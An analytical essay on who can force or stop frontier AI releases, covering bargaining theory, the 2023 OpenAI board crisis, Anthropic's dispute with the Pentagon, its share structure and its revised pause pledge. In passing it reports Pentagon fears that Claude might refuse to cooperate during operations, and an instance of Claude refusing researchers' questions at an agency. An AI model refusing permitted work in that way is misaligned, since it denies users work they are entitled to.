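A heavy punishment for a small flaw can also discourage people from looking for flaws. Amazon's researchers found a bypass, and days later a product they had tested was off the market. The next company to find one in a partner's model, or in its own, will have a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how hard they are to find. Such a scale would let a government save shutdowns for the worst cases. It would also suit Anthropic, because the Amazon technique presumably adds little to what existing tools can do and so would score low on at least that measure.

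Treating rival companies alike also matters when the government bans models. If several companies' models have the same weakness and the government bans only one, customers move to the others and the weakness remains. The banned company may also conclude that officials dislike it, and put its effort into lobbying instead of fixing the weakness.

The threat of a ban, like the fear of losing customers, works best on a company that has something to lose. Suppose that shipping early in the earlier example is worth 120 if it succeeds, so that even owners whose company is not at risk of closing prefer it to waiting (84 against 76). A 10 per cent chance that the government bans the product before it earns anything reduces the 84 to 75.6, which is less than 76, so the owners wait. But if the company will close unless it ships, they will ship even with a 90 per cent chance of a ban, because shipping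 is still worth 8.4 and waiting is worth nothing. To protect the public from a company in that position, a government has to be able to stop the release beforehand.

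## Who has the power to force or stop a release

Executives approve releases, but they depend on staff, investors and computing suppliers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A refusal matters if the party refusing is hard to do without and can bear the consequences. A government can also ban the product.

### Outside options and the length of a delay

A party's outside option is what it gets if it walks away from a deal. A better outside option gives the party more bargaining power, which is its ability to move a joint decision towards its own wishes. The mathematician John Nash published the standard formula in 1950. Under this formula, if two parties can pay each other, each gets its outside option plus half of what cooperation adds.

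Suppose an AI lab and its computing supplier can earn 100 together. Without a deal, the supplier could rent its computers to someone else for 40, and the lab could earn 10 on older machines. Cooperation therefore adds 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If they split that gain equally, the lab gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the supplier gets 40 + 25 = 65.

If a second supplier then offers the lab a deal worth 40, cooperation with the first supplier adds only 20, and the lab gets 40 + 10 = 50. The lab earns 15 more without switching suppliers or improving its model, simply because it could leave. In general,

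lab's share = (100 + lab's outside option − supplier's outside option) / 2.

The lab would therefore also gain if the supplier's alternative got worse. A party can increase its share by making the other side's alternative worse, which is usually the purpose of a threat.

The lab could take its extra 15 as more time for testing instead of money. If each month of delay costs the supplier 5, a three-month delay on the old terms would leave the supplier with 65 − 15 = 50, the same as an immediate release on the new terms. The second supplier's offer therefore lets the lab insist on about three months of extra testing. The supplier would never accept more than five months on the old terms, because a sixth would leave it with 35 and it could get 40 elsewhere. If the lab also loses customers because of the delay, it will probably ask for less time.

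In 1986 Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that the equal split depends on what happens while the parties argue. If neither earns anything until they agree, and they take turns making offers with no risk that talks collapse, a threat to leave works only if leaving is better than the deal. A supplier that can get 50 by staying won't leave for 40, so equally patient parties get 50 each in both versions of the example. The split then depends on which side can wait longer, which puts a lab whose cash runs out in July at a disadvantage. The equal split fits better when talks could break down at any moment and leave both sides with their outside options.

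### Being necessary does not settle the price

A party is indispensable if the others cannot replace its contribution in time at a bearable cost. For example, safety testers can be indispensable to a launch next week even if the lab could train replacements within a year.

Suppose a lab, a chip supplier and an investor can make a profit of 100 together, but nothing if any of them is missing. Each can truthfully claim that the whole 100 depends on it. The three claims add up to 300, so they can't all be shares of the profit.

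In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the total. The parties join one at a time, and each is credited with whatever it adds by joining. A party's share is the average of its credits over every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders, and only the last to join adds anything, because the other two can produce nothing without it. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6 × 100, or about 33.

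If a second, identical chip supplier appears, the lab and the investor are worth about 42 each and each chip supplier only about 8. The project still needs chips, but it can get them from either supplier. The Shapley value assigns credit but doesn't predict what each party will get, and a party willing to wreck the project may get more than a third of it.

A group can also be indispensable. If a company needs at least 60 of its 100 engineers to operate, one resignation will have little effect, but 41 engineers who resign together can shut it down. Their power depends on whether they can act together and whether each believes the others will.

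### Hold-up

A company loses bargaining power once it has spent money it can't recover. Suppose a project will earn 100, but the lab must first spend 30 on software that works only with one supplier's chips. If the lab and the supplier agree on terms beforehand and neither has another use for the project, they split the profit of 70 and get 35 each. If they bargain afterwards, the lab has already spent the 30, so they split the full 100. The supplier gets 50, and the lab has 20 left after its costs.

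Economists call this hold-up, and it can also prevent worthwhile projects. If the software cost 60, the project would still make a profit of 40, but the lab wouldn't start it because it would expect to lose 10 after the second round of bargaining.

Long contracts offer some protection against late demands, which is one reason AI companies make huge computing commitments. But a contract can't settle every later question, such as how much testing a future model will need. A safety tester whose signature is required can get more from the company a week before an announced launch than a year before. The same is true of an investor who wants the launch sooner and is withholding the last instalment.

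### Why OpenAI's board gave way

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. Four of its six directors backed the dismissal: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day.

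Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, got only a few minutes' warning before the board fired Altman. By Monday morning it had offered Altman and Brockman a new research unit to lead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

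OpenAI's board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make the company's 770 employees stay. Without them, it would have controlled a famous name and models that hardly anyone was left to run or improve. Microsoft had made leaving much more attractive by offering the staff similar work with the same colleagues. Microsoft could also fall back on its licence to OpenAI's technology.

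Closing OpenAI would also have done little for the board's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. The same people would probably have kept building similar systems at Microsoft, without a non-profit board above them. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. That might have been true if closing the company had stopped the work, but Microsoft's offer made that outcome unlikely.

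The threat may have been partly a bluff. Signing a letter is easy, and Business Insider later reported that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale in which they could have sold some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. But the directors had only days to decide, and if they had refused and the employees had carried out the threat, OpenAI would have had almost no staff left.

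They had also prepared badly. They gave the staff no detailed reasons for the dismissal, and Mira Murati, their interim chief executive, soon sided with Altman. The board might have kept enough staff to uphold the dismissal if it had had a committed successor and a documented case.

The board won some concessions in return for giving way. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale, which conducted it, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

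According to OpenAI's summary of that investigation, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that only postponed a launch would probably meet less resistance, because the staff would keep their chief executive and their shares. But a chief executive who strongly objected could threaten to leave, and after 2023 the directors would have to take the threat seriously.

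### The Pentagon's demand

A company can face a release decision long after launch, when a customer demands fewer safeguards. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the military has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or directly see how the military used the model.

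In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

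Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers did not raise them and would never have a veto over the military. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, made a broader complaint on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons developers are the Pentagon's supply chain. Neither use is among the two limits that Lin describes.

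The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government should make military decisions, since voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. But a supplier that declines to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe isn't making military decisions, as long as the army can buy elsewhere. "All lawful uses" is also a weak safeguard if Amodei is right that the law hasn't caught up with AI.

### How the threats changed the bargain

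Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, so the agreement was worth roughly 2 per cent of that per year. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, so the Pentagon had to threaten something worse than cancelling it.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency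 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors was aimed at Anthropic's ability to walk away from the Pentagon. If it did, it could now lose every customer that also sold to the military, not just one contract. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* (2026) recounts that when Lin first blocked the measures in March, she found that they "would cripple Anthropic".

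The Pentagon had weaker alternatives to Claude than Hegseth made it sound. When he announced the ban, he said Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months to allow a transition, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC, which Freedom Bunker cites. After designating Anthropic a risk, officials continued to negotiate and wrote that "we are very close here". Claude seems to have been hard to replace within weeks, though not necessarily within a year.

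The military had built Claude into its work, and Anthropic had spent 18 months getting a security clearance and had developed special models. Each side could therefore use the other's investment to press for better terms. The military demanded new terms, while Anthropic wanted only to keep two existing ones.

Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to treat the same company as both essential to national security and a danger to it. The Pentagon could answer that an essential supplier is especially dangerous if it might refuse to help. That would be a reason to find a second supplier and exclude Claude from critical systems, but not to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll.

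In Nash's formula, the parties agree whenever both can gain, but Anthropic and the Pentagon didn't. One reason may be that each also had to consider how others would react. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. Anthropic had argued that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose, which made it difficult to compromise quietly, even if doing so would have preserved some influence over how the military used Claude.

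### What the courts have decided

Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon used two laws. On August 27, Lin ruled against the President's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the first law. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) lists three grounds: the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no hearing beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after deployment. The government later abandoned that claim. Lin's injunction is permanent, but CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* notes that it doesn't require the government to use Anthropic's products.

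On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the law in Lin's case is about adversaries, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought Anthropic could constrain military operations by how it trains Claude, even without access to the model afterwards. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought this law also required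 hostile intent.

Some of the evidence the majority relied on looks weak. One piece was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By Lin's account, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Steptoe, the majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. But Amodei had written in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

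For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't enforce the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The press had reported no decision by early December.

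Anthropic has kept its two limits and puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has checked that figure. A start-up that depended on military contracts could hardly have absorbed such a loss.

### Voting control at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders protected themselves against shareholder pressure before the company listed its shares in November. Its prospectus describes five classes of shares with very different powers.

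| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | 49.9 per cent of the vote on general matters |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees | Votes on special matters, mostly in proportion to shares pledged to charity |
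| N | Google, Amazon and others | No ordinary vote |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide a shareholder vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, which was a little under a tenth of the company at the opening price.

However, shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. The board can overrule or replace the chief executive, and the founders don't control a majority of its seats. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Class F and Class A holders elect three directors: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, and a third the company had not yet named. The Trust elects the other four, who together could outvote the rest and stop a launch.

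The trustees have no financial stake in growth comparable to the founders'. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees also choose directors but don't vote on launches. If the directors they chose approved a release that the trustees thought dangerous, it might happen before the trustees could replace them.

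According to thezvi, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the original 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

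At OpenAI, the chief executive and staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rules give its own chief executive and staff a formal way to win such a dispute. Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious managers from impatient shareholders much better than it protects the public from founders and employees who want to launch. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a launch, but they may still want more money for the causes they support.

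### Which levers can stop a release

| Who acts | Lever | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff | Refusing to approve | Only if the company's rules require their approval |
| Safety staff | Resigning | Only if the company can't replace them in time |
| Safety staff | Disclosing a danger | Only if it moves someone with more power |
| Investors | Withholding money | Only if the company needs it before launch and can't get it elsewhere |
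| Computing suppliers | Withholding computers | Yes, for a hosted service with no other supplier |
| Founders and executives | Refusing to launch | Yes, until the board replaces them |
| Board | Forbidding the launch | Yes, if enough staff accept its authority |
| Government | Banning the product | Yes, within its legal reach |

Safety staff are usually in a weak position because they are few and their formal role is to advise. At OpenAI, executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team there, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI kept releasing models after he left. A threat to resign would be stronger if it came from everyone who can run a required test, at least until the company hired others or rewrote the requirement.

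Disclosure can work even when one person acts alone, because a single document may be enough to bring in a regulator or a court. A warning can delay a launch only if it comes beforehand. Disclosure is also risky. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers.

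Investors have the most power over a release before they pay. Suppose an investor withholds a final instalment of $20 million until outside testers have approved a model, and the lab would gain $15 million by launching without approval. The lab waits, because it would lose more than it gained. But if another investor would replace $12 million of the instalment, the lab would lose only $8 million by launching without approval, so it goes ahead.

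In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which could shrink to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. The condition had nothing to do with safety, and investors who want quick growth are more likely to use such terms to hurry a launch than to delay one. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November paid in full, so they cannot withhold a later instalment.

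A computing supplier could switch off a hosted model within minutes, but its contract may forbid that, and a lab with several suppliers can move some of the work to the others. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic and own part of it, but their shares carry no ordinary vote, so their leverage comes from contracts. They also earn more when people use Claude more, which gives them little reason to ask Anthropic to delay a release.

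Customers can usually only raise the financial cost of a release decision. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than a tenth. If one of them left over an unsafe release, the loss would hurt the company but would not stop the release.

Forcing a release is generally harder than stopping one, because it takes the cooperation of everyone whose work is essential to it. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for its refusal, but it did not get the company to agree to the two uses. The Defense Production Act might have overcome that refusal, but Hegseth never used it, and it is unclear whether the law can make a company supply an AI model on terms it rejects. To stop a release, however, a refusal has to last. A board that blocks a launch in March may get the same request in April, after a rival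 has launched. If the product is a set of downloadable weights, a single approval is enough, because the release can't be undone.

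## The argument that a careful developer must stay in business

A developer that refuses to release a model gives up revenue, and one that refuses often enough may fall behind its rivals or go out of business. Some developers argue that this would make the world less safe, because the companies left in the race would be less careful. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies and governments will build very powerful AI whether or not any one developer takes part.
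2. A careful developer at the frontier, meaning one that makes some of the most capable models, makes the outcome safer.
3. It can stay at the frontier only by selling products that compete with its rivals'.
4. It should therefore accept some releases that it would refuse if its survival did not depend on them.

Amodei gives the fullest version of the second step. He writes that Anthropic's founders hoped to lower the risk from every company's models by building AI carefully, publishing their safety methods and arguing for rules. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns that if a careful company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety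 research.

The fourth step isn't explicit in either document, but version 3.0 lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models pose little risk compared with what other companies' models pose anyway.

### How large a compromise the argument allows

The first three steps could all be true without justifying a particular release. The developer also has to compare the risk the release adds with the safety the world would lose if the developer dropped out. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12 per cent without the careful developer and 10 per cent with it, so its presence is worth 2 percentage points. Suppose also that refusing the release would make it 20 percentage points more likely to drop out. It should then release the model only if

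added risk < 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points.

A release that adds 0.3 points passes this test, and one that adds 0.5 fails.

The test is easy to misuse. A developer that considers ten releases one at a time, each adding 0.3 points of risk, will approve all ten. Together they add 3 points, more than the 2 points its presence was worth, so the world would have been safer if it had closed at the start. That 2-point benefit also depends on the developer being more careful than its rivals. If its compromises make it as careless as they are, its presence no longer justifies any added risk.

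### "Someone else will do it"

The philosopher Bernard Williams told a story about this excuse in 1973. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another man, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If only the results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the difference between what George does and what he fails to prevent, and left no room for George's own convictions.

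Williams's objection is more useful to an engineer choosing an employer than to a board deciding on a release. People a release might hurt care mainly about whether it makes them less safe, though they could fairly blame the company that hurt them even if another would have done the same.

Jonathan Glover gave more weight to consequences in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit takes a noticeable amount from anyone, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover argued that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. He was less strict about cases where somebody else really would do the same thing, but he thought that people who use this excuse tend to forget side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

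The excuse that someone worse would otherwise do the work fits George better than it fits an AI company. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the more zealous man out by taking it. But a careful company that enters the AI race adds a competitor without removing the careless ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams raises the average risk of disaster. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals partly follow, which implies that a single company affects the pace. These are only models, but they suggest that if one company left, the others would build the same systems somewhat later.

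Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best current practices are far from adequate.

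Nobody has a good estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. A three-month delay would be worth a lot if researchers used it to solve a safety problem, but very little if the companies used it to prepare to go faster. The first step of the argument is also partly self-fulfilling. If five companies each continue because the other four will, each company's decision helps give the others their reason to continue.

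### What only a frontier developer can contribute

Some dangers appear first in the newest models, so safety researchers need access to those models, though they don't necessarily have to work for the company that built them. OpenAI's November agreements give four outside organisations access to unfinished versions, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. But thezvi writes that the labs have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property. Outsiders also can't decide how a company trains its next model. A careful developer can try a new safeguard on a leading product and show its rivals that customers will still buy it, which would be hard for a university to do.

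A developer's influence on the law is easier to replace. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first, and argues that these voluntary standards informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. The timing makes some influence plausible, but the other companies and lawmakers might have acted the same way without Anthropic. Academics and campaign groups could argue for the same laws without having a product to sell. A developer can also show that a rule is affordable, but it has a reason to prefer rules that suit its business.

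Amodei says he uses recruitment to set an example. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. That sounds plausible, although he gives no figures. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a careful developer could fall to second or third place and keep some of its influence, which weakens the case for taking risks to stay first.

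Rivals can also copy a bad example. A company that cites competition when it weakens a safeguard gives every other company a precedent.

Even Anthropic would therefore find it hard to establish whether its presence makes the world safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company refers to its "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus but warns investors that it may not achieve it. The warning is accurate, although such warnings are routine.

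### How much revenue is enough

Anthropic could pay for its present safety research with far less revenue than it has now. In the one week for which it has published a figure, only about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety work. Most of its spending keeps it at the frontier, and this supports the argument only if being at the frontier makes its safety research and the example it sets much more valuable.

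Anthropic is also far from closing. It had roughly $237 billion after its share sale, so it could afford to postpone a launch. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its models against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the delays costly, and the company's market value had already fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion.

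Anthropic's purchase commitments will make longer delays harder. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* reports that Anthropic must pay its big suppliers even if it abandons a lease or doesn't use the computers. A company that signs such contracts can later say truthfully that it can't afford to delay a release. But it chose to sign them, so if it appeals to survival, it should also justify that choice. Otherwise a developer could excuse any future compromise by first signing contracts that make caution unaffordable.

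The need for revenue can also justify products that have little to do with safety. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's prospectus as calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. By that reasoning, a feature that keeps teenagers chatting longer also helps pay for safety research.

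The same reasoning can extend to much more dangerous work. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Amodei has proposed legal speed limits on this process because of its dangers. He can consistently want limits on everyone while refusing to fall behind alone. But if a company must do even work this dangerous to survive, then the need to stay competitive doesn't limit what the company may do, and any limit has to come from somewhere else, such as a law or a promise the company made earlier.

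### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made such a promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first safety framework, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The pledge did not depend on what rivals did, and in 2024 Anthropic still described it as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

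In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the pledge with commitments that do depend on rivals. They concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
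| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race against careless rivals, where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Version 3.0 does not require a delay in that case. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can usually approve the risk report themselves, but if the comparison with competitors plays a major part in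 the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. This is a useful check because the trustees have less to gain from a launch.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, capability thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against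 the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These difficulties are real, but they don't by themselves justify dropping the pledge. Anthropic had handled ambiguous results by applying the stricter safeguards, and it could have kept doing so. A promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate is also meant for the case in which adequate safeguards are impossible. Anthropic's conclusion therefore requires the further claim that pausing while competitors continue would make the world less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made this argument to TIME, saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

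Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that such a harmful pause had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Changing the rule early and openly was more honest than breaking it during a launch. The early change also means nobody has seen whether the company would have kept the pledge, or whether keeping it would have done the damage Anthropic feared.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new rules. thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the pledge had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written that into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader who saw his remark on thezvi's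 post asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming it is bad. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected revisions to meet such resistance. He is right that companies will promise less if the public treats every correction as a betrayal. But Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. A pledge to pause can attract such people only if they expect the company to keep it when pausing would cost it money.

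Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company remains free to pause in cases the rules don't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this clarification and states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases. Any company may consider pausing, so this restores little of the old pledge. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Trust request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced oversight by staff by guaranteeing access to the complete reports to only about 200 employees, whereas everyone with regular clearance previously received them. Anthropic attributed this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

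In October, Anthropic promised a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). November's six-week delay was more than the current rules required. Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its tests found a danger while a rival was about to launch.

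### The case for closing

The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* draws the opposite conclusion from the same competitive pressure. It proposes that one leading company, no matter which, should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe and doesn't want to be responsible for human extinction. Governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars to make this point, and rivals that claim to want a slowdown would see a competitor actually stop. The essay concedes that the closure probably wouldn't produce good regulation or an agreement to slow down, but argues that racing while doing some safety research is even less likely to work.

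Critics reply that the company's safety research would end. The essay answers that this research does little to reduce the risk of AI taking over, which is really a rejection of the second step of the staying-in-business argument. The earlier numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose again that the risk is 10 per cent with the company and 12 per cent without it, and that closing might prompt rules that cut the risk to 4 per cent. If the chance of this is q, the expected risk after closing is

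12 − 8q per cent,

which is below 10 only if q is above 25 per cent. If the company's presence lowers the risk by only half a point, closing is better whenever q is above about 6 per cent. And if its presence speeds up the race enough to raise the risk overall, closing is better even if no government notices.

Another objection to Anthropic closing is that rivals would take over its customers and staff. OpenAI's employees were ready to move to Microsoft together in 2023, and they could have carried on much the same work there. One commenter on the essay imagines a rival's chief executive telling investors the next day that AI is so powerful that a competitor closed out of fear, but that his own firm has a new safety technique. Another commenter thinks closing could still slow the field meaningfully if Anthropic's researchers refused to work on making AI more capable anywhere else.

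The public might not believe a company's stated reason for closing. Several commenters expected people to say that the company knew it couldn't win, or that its leaders had gone mad. Some worried that if Anthropic closed, it would look like surrender to the White House, though one thought that waiting a couple of months would solve most of this problem. The announcement would be most convincing from a company that was clearly winning, but that company would also have the most to lose by closing.

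Closing could also be dangerous if the company did it badly. According to the essay, Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. But Anthropic owes its suppliers enormous sums, and they could make claims against its assets, including its models. The government might also demand the models. A company that wanted to close for safety reasons would have to keep its model weights from going to a less careful owner.

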